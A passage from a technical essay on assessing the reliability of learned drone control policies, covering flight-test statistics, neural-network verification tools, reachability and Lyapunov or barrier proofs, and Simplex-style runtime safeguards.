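Some of this information could be collected away from the front. A unit could first define what counts as an attempt, then fly drones with inert payloads and protected recorders against a copy of the enemy's jammer and recover every aircraft. The test would not include an enemy trying to find new weaknesses, but engineers would know whether a drone missed because it never saw the target, followed the wrong one, or saw the right one and chose a bad manoeuvre.

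## Reliability statistics: how many flights would be enough

Engineers who recover every drone from a test range can count attempts as well as failures, which is rarely possible with reports from a war. A simple calculation then turns these counts into an upper limit on the failure rate. It works well for ordinary flying, but it depends on assumptions that unexpected conditions tend to break.

### The rule of three

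Suppose a policy fails with probability p on every flight, and the result of one flight has no effect on the next. The chance of n flights in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long run of successes would take a lot of luck. Statisticians commonly rule out any failure rate that would need luck of 1 in 20 or worse, so the limit is the value of p at which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

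p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 per cent after 300 flights without a failure. The table gives the exact number of flights needed for several targets, and shows how many more are needed if one flight fails.

| Failure rate to rule out | Flights needed, no failures | Flights needed, one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
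| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

A team that flies 20 times a day would need 150 days for 2,995 flights. That is practical for a small four-rotor drone, but probably not for a jet. A good policy can also fail the test. One that fails once in 2,000 flights, half the target rate of 1 in 1,000, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 flights without a failure.

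Most of the experiments on real drones are far smaller than this. MAVEN, which adapted to added mass and weakened rotors, succeeded in all nine of its reported real flights. Even if all nine had tested one policy in one condition, which they did not, they would rule out only failure rates above 28 per cent.

### What 43 racing flights can show

When some flights fail, an interval for the true success rate is more useful than a one-sided limit. A standard choice is the Wilson interval:

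( s + z²/2n ± z √( s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here s is the observed share of successes, n is the number of flights, and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. M23, the most dependable of the MonoRace racing networks, completed 38 of 43 flights, so s is 0.884. The interval runs from about 76 to 95 per cent. (The slightly wider range of 75 to 96 per cent given earlier comes from another common method, Clopper–Pearson.)

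Forty-three flights are too few to show whether M23 crashes once in 20 flights or once in four. A commander might accept the first rate for a reconnaissance drone but refuse the second. Measuring a failure rate near 12 per cent to within a fifth of its value would take more than 700 flights.

Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of M23's mishaps to hardware or development work. Researchers studying only the network could reasonably exclude those flights, provided they set the exclusion rule before seeing the results. But an operator who has to send the drone on a mission should count them, because they can lose the drone to a loose camera cable as well as to a bad motor command.

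### Failure rates too low to test

The number of flights needed grows in proportion to the reliability claimed, and for very strict targets it becomes impractically large. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates the testing time for software that lives depend on, such as aircraft controls. The requirement it uses is at most one failure in a billion 10-hour missions. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

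Engineers could measure how much a program improves as they correct its faults and extrapolate from that, but this can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first correction to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 corrections, but the remaining faults cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

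This argument applies to extreme targets. Butler and Finelli accept that experiments can measure failure rates in what they call the low and moderate ranges, and a small drone that may lose one flight in 100 falls well within them. Littlewood similarly concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be claimed with scientific justification. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that such figures are worth having where they can be obtained. Ashmore shows that this is possible in at least one meaningful case, but doubts that it will always be practical.

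Simulation has made very long tests more feasible since 1993. A cluster that simulated a million hours of flight every hour would complete 10 billion hours in 14 months. However, the test would cover only failures that the simulator can produce, which did not include MonoRace's overloaded accelerometer.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same statistics to driverless cars for RAND in 2016. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars did no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent is harder still, because the precision depends on the number of deaths observed:

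deaths needed = (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving for the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are much more common, so a few million miles without any would be enough to show a rate below that of human drivers.

### What 270 million miles left open

Driverless cars have since covered distances that seemed unattainable in 2016. Cars run by Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). The company says they have had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had.

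An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports the general direction. It found that Waymo's robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Those figures imply about 64 crashes. If the crashes were independent, the true rate is between about 1.0 and 1.6 per million miles, so chance cannot explain the difference. However, the advantage varied widely by city. The crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

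On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. California's motor vehicle department also cited a car that had tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. On 11 November the department barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo paused its freeway rides nationwide. The company had already restricted the service and made corrections after similar incidents in May.

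The crash record did not help predict these incidents. Nobody was hurt and nothing collided, so by Waymo's account they add nothing to the crash statistics. Waymo had carried passengers on California's freeways only since November 2025, so freeways probably account for a small part of the 270 million miles, and freeway closures for a tiny part of that. Construction closures are also ordinary events, and a military drone is likely to meet stranger conditions after far less testing.

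### Conditions that the tests leave out

The effect on the failure rate is easy to calculate. Suppose 1 per cent of missions meet a condition that no test included, and the policy fails in half of them. The overall failure rate is

F = 0.99 f + 0.01 × 0.5

where f is the failure rate in ordinary conditions. Even if f is zero, F is 0.5 per cent. A team that had flown 2,995 ordinary flights without a failure would put its upper limit at 0.1 per cent, and the true rate would be at least five times that. Another 100,000 ordinary flights would lower the calculated limit to about 0.003 per cent and leave the real failure rate where it was.

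If the new condition had been as common in testing as in real missions, about 30 of the 2,995 test flights would have included it and about 15 would have failed, so the team would have noticed. The calculation is wrong when the condition is missing from the tests, perhaps because the enemy had not yet built the jammer or because the drones were tested in a desert but used in a forest.

If a military wants an overall failure rate below 0.1 per cent, and unexpected conditions affect 1 per cent of missions, the policy must fail in fewer than a tenth of those missions, even if it is perfect in all the others. Once testers have thought of a condition, 29 flights in it without a failure would be enough to show this with 95 per cent confidence. If they waited for the condition to arise by chance, they would need about 2,900 flights to get those 29.

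A test team can estimate how often conditions nobody has thought of will still turn up, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Suppose that 1,000 test flights included 12 kinds of trouble that occurred exactly once, each on a different flight. On each of those 12 flights, the drone met something that it did not meet on the other 999, so the team can reasonably expect something new on roughly 12 of the next 1,000 flights. The estimate does not measure how the policy would cope, and it fails if the drone moves to a different theatre. Still, a team that sees something new every week has good reason to distrust a limit of 0.1 per cent.

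TCAS, the collision-warning system on airliners, is an older example of a system whose safety figure holds only under certain conditions. It reduces the risk by a factor of about 62 if both aircraft carry it and both crews follow its advice, according to the review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025). Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, one crew followed an air traffic controller's conflicting instruction instead of the system's, and two aircraft collided.

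### When 3,000 flights are not 3,000 trials

The rule of three also assumes that every flight tests the same policy, has the same chance of failure, and is independent of the others. Drone programmes routinely violate all three assumptions.

**Retraining.** Flights by an earlier version do not automatically count towards a retrained network's record, as with the X-62A's frequently revised agents. The MonoRace team trained M22 by starting from M23 and changing the rewards, so M23's 43 flights are only indirect evidence about M22. In the tournament the team won, M17 flew the quarter-final and its retrained successor, M16, flew the semi-final and final. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, made the same point to Sataua about Waymo, whose software and cars have kept changing while the miles accumulated. If a team needs 150 days of flights to support its claim but retrains every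 month, it will replace each version before it has finished testing it.

A failure rate averaged over all past missions can mislead when the enemy adapts. Suppose a policy fails in 1 per cent of its first 1,000 missions, then the enemy finds a weakness and it fails in half of the next 100. The overall failure rate is 5.5 per cent, which describes neither period and badly understates the danger on the next flight. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (Panda, 2026) reports simulations in which a learned navigation system completed about 98 per cent of ordinary missions but only 28 to 29 per cent under disturbances chosen to make it fail.

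Suppose a unit has 100 drones running the same network, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing on any given day. If they fail independently, the unit loses an average of one drone a day, and the chance of losing ten or more in a day is less than one in a million. But suppose all the failures come from a single condition, such as low sun on wet ground, which occurs on 1 per cent of days and makes the network fail every time. The average loss is still one drone a day, but the unit loses all 100 drones on one day in 100.

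Shared failures weaken the test results too. A campaign of 30 days with 100 drones in the air each day produces 3,000 flights. If the weather, the site and the network are the same for all the drones on a given day, and these decide whether they fail, then there have really been only 30 trials. Thirty trials without a failure give an upper limit of 9.5 per cent instead of 0.1. Reality will usually be somewhere in between, and survey statisticians have a rough correction for it:

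effective number of flights = n / ( 1 + (m − 1)ρ )

where m is the number of drones that fly together and ρ is the correlation between their results. Even a modest correlation of 0.1 reduces the 3,000 flights to about 275.

Experience with conventional software suggests that giving different drones different networks will protect against shared failures less than one would hope. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who had 27 versions of the same program written separately and ran them all on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, presumably because some inputs were hard for everyone. Networks trained in the same simulator with similar rewards have even more in common. Small tests can easily miss joint failures. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 hours but fail together once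 in 100,000 hours, a year of testing will most likely show no joint failure.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of shared failures across a fleet of drones with learned policies. It would not be hard to start by flying two separately trained networks through the same few hundred difficult conditions and counting how often both fail.

### Searching for failures instead of waiting for them

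When failures are rare, testers can search for them in a simulator. In adaptive stress testing, a second learning program controls disturbances such as gusts and sensor errors. It earns a reward when the drone fails, and a larger one when the disturbances that caused the failure were fairly likely. The search therefore favours plausible failures over those caused by extreme conditions, such as a hurricane, that would bring down any drone.

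*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied this method and a related one to a commercial self-driving truck system. Both found failures where ordinary random testing had found none. The researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns in a large dataset, to look for sensor errors common to the failures. Engineers can fix a shared pattern of errors more easily than a list of separate failures.

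A list of failures is not yet a failure rate, though, because the search deliberately makes them common. Importance sampling corrects for this. Testers draw conditions from a distribution g(x) that favours dangerous ones, then give each result a weight to undo the exaggeration:

F ≈ (1/n) Σ ( q(xᵢ) / g(xᵢ) ) × failᵢ

Here q(x) is again how often condition x occurs in real use, and failᵢ is 1 if simulated flight i fails and 0 otherwise.

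Suppose a violent gust occurs on one flight in 10,000, the policy fails in half of those gusts, and it never fails otherwise. Testers simulate 1,000 flights and put the gust into half of them. About 250 flights fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimated failure rate is 250 × 0.0002/1,000, which is the correct rate of 1 in 20,000. Random testing would have needed 5 million flights to produce as many failures. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) combines this sampling with a search for dangerous regions to certify the chance of failure from a given set of starting positions.

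The saving depends on knowing q(x). If the gust really occurs on one flight in 1,000, the estimate is too low by a factor of ten, and the simulated results would not reveal the mistake. The method also misses any failure in a condition that g(x) never draws.

For civil aircraft, q(x) can come from data. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* describes models of how aircraft meet, built from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. One part of such a model draws the starting positions of two aircraft and another moves them forward step by step, so testers can generate any number of realistic encounters. For new types of aircraft there may be too little data, and modellers have to rely on expert judgement. An air force has similar radar data for its own training area, but nothing comparable for the behaviour of an enemy it has not yet fought.

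### Adding what engineers already know

The rule of three assumes that nothing is known about the policy before its first flight, but in practice engineers have simulations, component tests and experience with similar drones. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for system-safety specialists, objects to Kalra and Paddock's calculation because it leaves out this kind of prior evidence. Nobody would put a car on the road without good reasons to think it safe, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to that confidence.

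Bayes' rule answers it. Take a simplified case in which a policy is either good, failing once in 10,000 flights, or bad, failing once in 100. A good policy has a 97 per cent chance of completing 300 flights without a failure, and a bad one has a 4.9 per cent chance. After 300 successful flights:

| Confidence beforehand that the policy is good | Confidence after 300 flights without failure |
|---|---|
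| 10% | 69% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 90% | 99.4% |

With strong earlier evidence, 300 flights can support a claim that would otherwise take nearly 30,000. But this result depends mostly on the first column. The example also leaves out policies that fail once in 1,000 flights, which would pass the test 74 per cent of the time. Including them would make the results much less impressive. According to the mailing-list post, strong claims remain hard to prove, and the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence. The initial confidence is the weak point for unexpected conditions, since it usually rests on simulations and tests of expected ones.

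Conformal prediction avoids the need for a prior opinion. Suppose a drone predicts where a moving obstacle will be one second later, and engineers have recorded the size of its error in 99 past encounters. They sort the errors and pick the 95th smallest, say 1.8 metres. If the next encounter is drawn from the same source as the others, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that its error will be no larger than 1.8 metres, so the drone can add that much to its safety margin. In general, for n recorded errors and an accepted risk of α, the margin is the error with rank

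k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The method assumes nothing about the network or how its errors are distributed, which makes it attractive for neural networks. However, it still needs many recorded encounters when the acceptable risk is small. For a risk of 1 in 1,000, the formula needs at least 999, and with exactly 999 the margin is the largest error among them.

A related approach, *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025), uses the same sample data to design a controller and to put a lower bound on its chance of success, which is useful when flights are expensive. The researchers tested it, sometimes with only 50 samples, on a simulated drone that had to reach a goal while avoiding forbidden areas. They repeated the whole procedure 100 times to compare the bounds with the true success rates.

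Both guarantees require future cases to come from the same source as the recorded ones. If the 999 encounters all involved birds and other drones, the margin is not guaranteed for a missile that steers towards the drone. Engineers could record missile encounters and recalculate the margin, but drones would first have to survive enough of them.

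## Mathematical proofs about neural network controllers

A proof about the network itself covers every input in a stated set, however rare, so it does not depend on future conditions resembling recorded ones. It still holds if an opponent finds the worst input in the set.

### What a verifier proves

A verifier is a program that takes a network π, a set of inputs S and a set of acceptable outputs Y, and tries to prove that

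π(x) is in Y for every x in S

For a drone, S might contain every speed up to 20 metres per second and every tilt up to 60 degrees, and Y might contain every motor command below some limit. The verifier may find a proof, or it may find a counterexample, which is an input in S whose output falls outside Y. It may also run out of time before finding either.

Since S contains infinitely many inputs, a verifier cannot try them one by one and has to compute with whole ranges. Take a tiny network with two inputs, a and b, that both lie between 0 and 1:

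y = max(0, 2a − b) − max(0, a)

The function max(0, z), known as a ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Many networks consist only of weighted sums and ReLUs. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, follows the smallest and largest possible values through each step:

- 2a − b lies between −1 and 2, so max(0, 2a − b) lies between 0 and 2.
- max(0, a) lies between 0 and 1.
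- y therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

The true range is −0.5 to 1. To reach 2, a would have to be 1 in the first term and 0 in the second, but interval arithmetic does not track that both terms contain the same a. The result is correct but loose, since it proves that y never exceeds 2 but does not give a proof to an engineer who needs y to stay at or below 1.5.

Splitting the range of a at 0.5 gives tighter bounds on y. The same steps give −0.5 to 1 in the lower half and −1 to 1.5 in the upper half. Every input lies in one of the halves, so y is at most 1.5. Splitting the range into four equal parts tightens the bounds to −0.75 and 1.25, and more parts bring them as close to the true range as needed. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of inputs, however, because dividing each input's range into ten parts produces 100,000 pieces for five inputs and a trillion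 for twelve.

### From Reluplex to the tools of 2026

A verifier can also split the problem into cases based on what each ReLU does. A ReLU passes on a positive input and otherwise outputs zero, so the arithmetic within each case is linear and easy to solve. But a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as a major obstacle for earlier solvers.

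*Reluplex* (2017), by Katz, Barrett and colleagues, introduced an algorithm that postpones most of the splitting. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the algorithm temporarily allows a ReLU's output to be wrong for its input and repairs the mismatch later. Suppose it is checking whether y in the example can reach 1.2. It might first try a = 0.5 and b = 0 with a ReLU output of 1.7, which makes y equal 1.2. But the input of that ReLU is 1, so its output should also be 1. If repairs keep failing, the algorithm splits this ReLU into its two cases. If the input is positive, y = a − b, which is at most 1. If it is negative, y = −a, which is at most 0. Neither case allows 1.2, so the algorithm has proved that y always stays below it.

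The method could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. It was tested on an early prototype of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system that used neural networks in place of large tables. The prototype has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and motion of two aircraft and scores five possible turn instructions. For example, a property might require that the network never advises "no turn" when another aircraft is close and straight ahead.

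Later verifiers replaced intervals with straight-line bounds, which preserve the link between the two terms containing a. Write z for 2a − b, which lies between −1 and 2. Over that range, max(0, z) never rises above the line 2(z + 1)/3, so

y ≤ 2(2a − b + 1)/3 − a = (a − 2b + 2)/3 ≤ 1

For the lower bound, max(0, z) is at least αz for any slope α between 0 and 1. Choosing α = 0.5 gives

y ≥ 0.5(2a − b) − a = −0.5b ≥ −0.5

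These two lines recover the true range without any splitting. In larger networks, they usually give a range wider than the true one, and the verifier splits the pieces that remain undecided. In the name of α,β-CROWN, the leading tool of this kind, α stands for these adjustable slopes and β for multipliers that let the bounds use each split. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor.

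An annual competition measures progress. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025, and the 2026 results cover thirteen tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks. These questions originally took between seconds and days to answer, and some computations never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all of them within a limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47. α,β-CROWN usually needed less than three seconds per question.

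This speed matters for a team that keeps retraining its policy, because a proof, like a flight record, holds for only one set of weights. The team could rerun 186 three-second checks on a new version in about ten minutes. Engineers can also run the tool from MATLAB, and MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* explains the steps.

Verifiers can be wrong. The organisers penalised eight of the thirteen tools for incorrect answers or missing counterexamples, including α,β-CROWN, which made one such error on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but a drone's processor rounds numbers. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require every tool to produce a proof that others can check. Until then, it seems wise to run two unrelated verifiers on anything important.

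### From one decision to a whole flight

A proof about a single decision leaves open where a series of decisions will take the drone. To cover a flight, the verifier also needs a model of how the drone moves:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ), wₜ), with wₜ in W

Here xₜ is the drone's state at step t, such as its position, velocity and tilt, and wₜ is a disturbance such as a gust, which may take any value in the set W. The reachable set contains every state the drone could be in at a given step. It starts as the set of possible starting states, X₀, and grows or shrinks from there:

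Xₜ₊₁ = { f(x, π(x), w) : x in Xₜ, w in W }

Verifiers can rarely compute these sets exactly, so they compute larger sets Rₜ that are certain to contain them. If A is the set of unsafe states and G the goal, the flight is safe and successful when

Rₜ ∩ A = ∅ at every step t, and Rₜ ⊆ G at some step t

If Rₜ overlaps A, the drone may still be safe, because the overlap may contain only states it can never reach. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) explains how such states get into Rₜ. The quickest methods put a box around the set at every step, which discards the relationships between position, speed and tilt, much as interval arithmetic lost track of *a*. The next step starts from a box that is already too big. If each step overstated the set's width by 5 per cent, the computed set would be more than 11 times as wide as the true one after 50 steps.

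The best recent result for a full quadrotor model comes from another competition, described in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026). The model has twelve state variables, and a network with three layers of 64 neurons issues a new command every 0.1 seconds. The drone starts level, up to 0.4 metres from a reference point along each axis and moving at up to 0.4 metres per second. It has five seconds to settle within 6 centimetres of a height of 1 metre.

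A tool called CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach, a relative of α,β-CROWN, divided the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting set 100 times narrower in each of six dimensions, a trillionth of the original volume. Akinwande and colleagues also tried four tools, including CORA, on a version of the problem that computes the motion in separate time steps, and none produced a proof. A five-second climb by a simulated drone is therefore close to the limit of what these tools can do.

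Sasaki and colleagues also report results for a simplified collision-avoidance system, in which small networks advise a pilot once a second. The aircraft is descending towards another one about 130 feet (40 metres) below, and the two must stay more than 100 feet apart in height for ten seconds. At an initial descent of 19.5 feet per second, CORA proved that they do. At 22.5 feet per second, CORA proved it for a pilot who always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, but found a counterexample for one who chooses the worst.

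ACAS Xu shows why the whole encounter matters. Researchers had studied single decisions by its neural networks for years before Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the networks together with the aircraft's movement and concluded that the neural network compression of an early prototype was unsafe. Their paper, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, is cited in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025).

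### Lyapunov and barrier functions

Errors accumulate in reachable sets because the verifier follows the flight step by step. The verifier can avoid this if engineers find a function of the state that every step changes in the right direction.

A Lyapunov function V resembles the height of a ball in a bowl. It is zero at the state x* where the drone should settle and positive everywhere else, and it falls at every step:

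V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x in the region

V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x) for every x in the region except x*

Suppose a drone is e metres to one side of its path, and its controller removes a tenth of the error at each step, so the next error is 0.9e. With V = e², the next value is 0.81e², which is smaller unless e is zero. This check covers a flight of any length. In more complicated cases, engineers also have to show that the drone cannot leave the region where the conditions hold. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) does this by searching for the largest value of V below which every state passes the check, each time trying a value halfway between one that works and one that fails.

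A barrier function B is for staying out of danger, whether or not the drone settles anywhere. It has to satisfy three conditions:

B(x) ≥ 0 for every starting state

B(x) < 0 for every unsafe state

if B(x) ≥ 0, then B(f(x, π(x), w)) ≥ 0 for every w in W

The drone starts on the safe side, and no step can take it across. Suppose the drone in the example must stay within 2 metres of its path, and wind pushes it by up to 0.2 metres per step. Let B = 2 − |e|. From the edge of the corridor, the next error is at most 0.9 × 2 + 0.2 = 2 metres, so the drone stays inside for ever. With pushes of 0.3 metres, the next error could be 2.1 metres and the proof fails. (Engineers can also use barrier functions during the flight to correct a policy's commands, which is a separate use.)

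Finding V or B is the hard part. Designers often train a second network to serve as the function and ask a verifier to check it. The table compares the best results for such functions with the others:

| Task | Size | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Single decisions by ACAS Xu | 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | All 186 questions answered, usually in under 3 s each |
| Lyapunov conditions for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane | 6 state variables | All 80 answered, 68 of them proofs |
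| Barrier-type conditions for common control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, 2 to 6 state variables | All 12 answered, 6 of them proofs |
| Five-second climb by a full quadrotor model | 3 layers of 64 neurons, 12 state variables | Proved in 33 s |

According to Kaulen and colleagues, a small network replaces the real equations of motion for the quadrotor in the second row, so the proof applies to an approximation of a model.

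The way a controller is trained can make proofs about it much easier. Sasaki and colleagues compare two controllers of the same size, both trained by reinforcement learning to steer a simulated robot around an obstacle. One was trained on single states and the other on sets of possible states. CORA took 412 seconds to complete the proof for the first and 2.3 seconds for the second. A team that wants proofs should therefore plan for them before training.

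### Memory, cameras and the small drone policies

RAPTOR, the policy that flew ten different drones, has 2,084 parameters, about a sixth as many as one ACAS Xu network. MonoRace's racing policy has three layers of 64 units, the same as the controller in the quadrotor climb. Both policies should be small enough for proofs about single decisions, such as a limit on how much a small change in measured speed can change the motor commands.

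RAPTOR's memory makes a longer proof difficult because the verifier has to treat the network's 16 stored numbers as additional state variables. These numbers have no obvious physical meaning, so it is hard to say which combinations can occur. The verifier could instead track them from take-off, but at 100 steps per second, each second of flight adds 100 linked copies of the network. The proof would also have to cover every drone RAPTOR might be flying, as well as the first moments of flight, when the stored numbers do not yet reflect the drone's weight.

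Some verifiers accept recurrent networks, but the 2026 competition's benchmark overview includes no recurrent networks. Researchers have made progress with a related kind of memory, the learned observer, which is a network that estimates the parts of the state that the sensors do not measure. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) describe a benchmark for a quadrotor with a learned observer in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*.

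MonoRace has no such memory, but it makes 500 decisions per second, so a 17-second race takes 8,500 steps, compared with 50 in the quadrotor climb. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that frequent control steps are one reason most tools failed on another of their benchmarks, a pole balanced on a cart. No published proof seems to cover a full flight by either RAPTOR or MonoRace. A Lyapunov or barrier function would be more promising than reachable sets, at least for hovering or staying in a corridor.

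Camera images cause a different problem, because nobody can write down the set of all pictures of a gate in fog. Even a picture of only 32 by 56 pixels in three colours gives a network 5,376 inputs. Verifiers can handle large image networks if the set of images is tiny. In one benchmark from Ladner and colleagues, three tools settled 99 of 100 questions about networks with up to 7.4 million parameters. In these questions, the camera could move by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, which a drone flying at 10 metres per second covers in a millionth of a second.

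Another approach is to train a network that generates the camera image for a given distance to an obstacle, then verify it together with the network that processes the image. The input set becomes small and meaningful again, but the proof covers only images that the first network can generate. MonoRace avoids the problem in the policy by never giving it pixels. A separate neural network detects the gates in each image, and the drone's software combines the result with a model of the drone to estimate the drone's position. A proof about the policy would then need a limit on the error in that estimate, which is hard to prove because the estimate depends on the image network.

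### What an unexpected condition does to a proof

A proof about a flight covers only the modelled dynamics, the stated set of inputs and disturbances, and the written specification. An unexpected condition can fall outside any of these, so better verifiers alone will not settle whether a policy is reliable.

The proof for the quadrotor climb assumes that the drone has a fixed mass of 1.4 kilograms and that there is no wind. It would not apply if the drone were carrying a bottle of water or had a chipped propeller. Even a small difference in timing can matter. Three tools proved that a controller keeps a simulated pendulum within its limits when it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. A fourth tool, immrax, assumed continuous updates and found a counterexample for the same network. On a real drone, a busy processor or a slow sensor could change the timing without anyone noticing.

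The Dutch interceptor's early policy misbehaved when its clock input grew far beyond the values in training. A proof for short engagements would not have covered this, but checking that every input was within the proven range would have caught it. That check cannot catch a false satellite position that is within the range. The proof would still hold for the position the policy received, but the drone would be somewhere else.

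The collision-avoidance benchmark requires 100 feet of vertical separation and ignores horizontal distance. The aircraft start 25 seconds away from meeting, so one that breaks the rule within the first ten seconds may still have time to climb away. Other specifications leave out something that matters. For example, engineers might prove that a drone never descends below 50 metres, but that drone would collide if it had to go lower to avoid another aircraft. Nobody has a formula for the right response to a radar that appears halfway through a mission.

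I think proofs are most valuable for rare or deliberately chosen conditions, where statistical evidence from testing is weakest, as long as those conditions fall within a set that engineers can describe well. Thousands of test flights could easily miss a dangerous combination of speed, tilt and battery voltage that a verifier would find in seconds. Proofs help much less with conditions that nobody has described.

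### Widening the bounds

Defenders of proof reasonably reply that engineers can make the sets larger. W can include violent gusts, a range of masses and a weakened rotor, and the starting set can include large errors in the estimated position. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) addresses such estimation errors. A proof over the larger sets holds for any combination within the bounds, including many that nobody specifically imagined. For example, a proof that allows for any sideways push up to a certain strength holds whether the push comes from wind, a bird or a bent propeller.

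The cost is caution. In the corridor example, the error can grow to ten times the largest push per step, because the controller removes only a tenth of the error each time. A drone half a metre wide then needs this much room:

| Largest push per step | Largest error either side | Narrowest safe gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 1 m | 2.5 m |
| 0.2 m | 2 m | 4.5 m |
| 0.5 m | 5 m | 10.5 m |

If the engineers require a proof that covers pushes of 0.5 metres, the drone must avoid a 5-metre gap even on a calm day. A more forceful controller would need less room, but the motors limit how forceful it can be. If the wind is too strong or the drone loses too much thrust, no controller can keep it in the corridor, so the verifier will not find a proof. Wider sets also make the computation harder, as JuliaReach's results on the quadrotor show.

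Engineers could restrict the drone less by proving separate cases, for example flight through narrow gaps in light wind and through only wide gaps in strong wind. The drone would then need a dependable way to tell which case applies, and it could be wrong just after a sudden change in conditions. An opponent could also feed it false measurements that indicate calm conditions.

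## Tests of safeguards that override the policy in flight

Proving that a drone will stay within its limits for a whole flight is difficult because the proof has to cover every command the policy might give. Engineers can avoid much of that work with a runtime safeguard, a separate component that checks the policy's commands during the flight and overrides the dangerous ones. If the safeguard works, the drone should stay within its limits even when the policy makes mistakes.

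### The Simplex arrangement

The standard design is called Simplex, and *GURU* (2026) traces it to work by Sha in 2001. It combines an untrusted policy with a monitor, a switching rule and a trusted fallback controller. At every step:

1. The policy proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state the drone would reach by following it.
3. The switching rule tests whether the fallback controller could still keep the drone safe from that state.
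4. If it could, the drone carries out the policy's command. Otherwise the fallback controller takes over.

In symbols:

a = π(o) if f(x, π(o)) is in R, and a = b(x) otherwise

Here x is the drone's state, f is a model of how it moves, and b is the fallback controller. R is the set of recoverable states, from which the fallback can keep the drone within its limits. R is smaller than the set of safe states. For example, a drone flying at 10 metres per second towards a wall 2 metres away has not hit anything yet, but the fallback can no longer prevent a crash.

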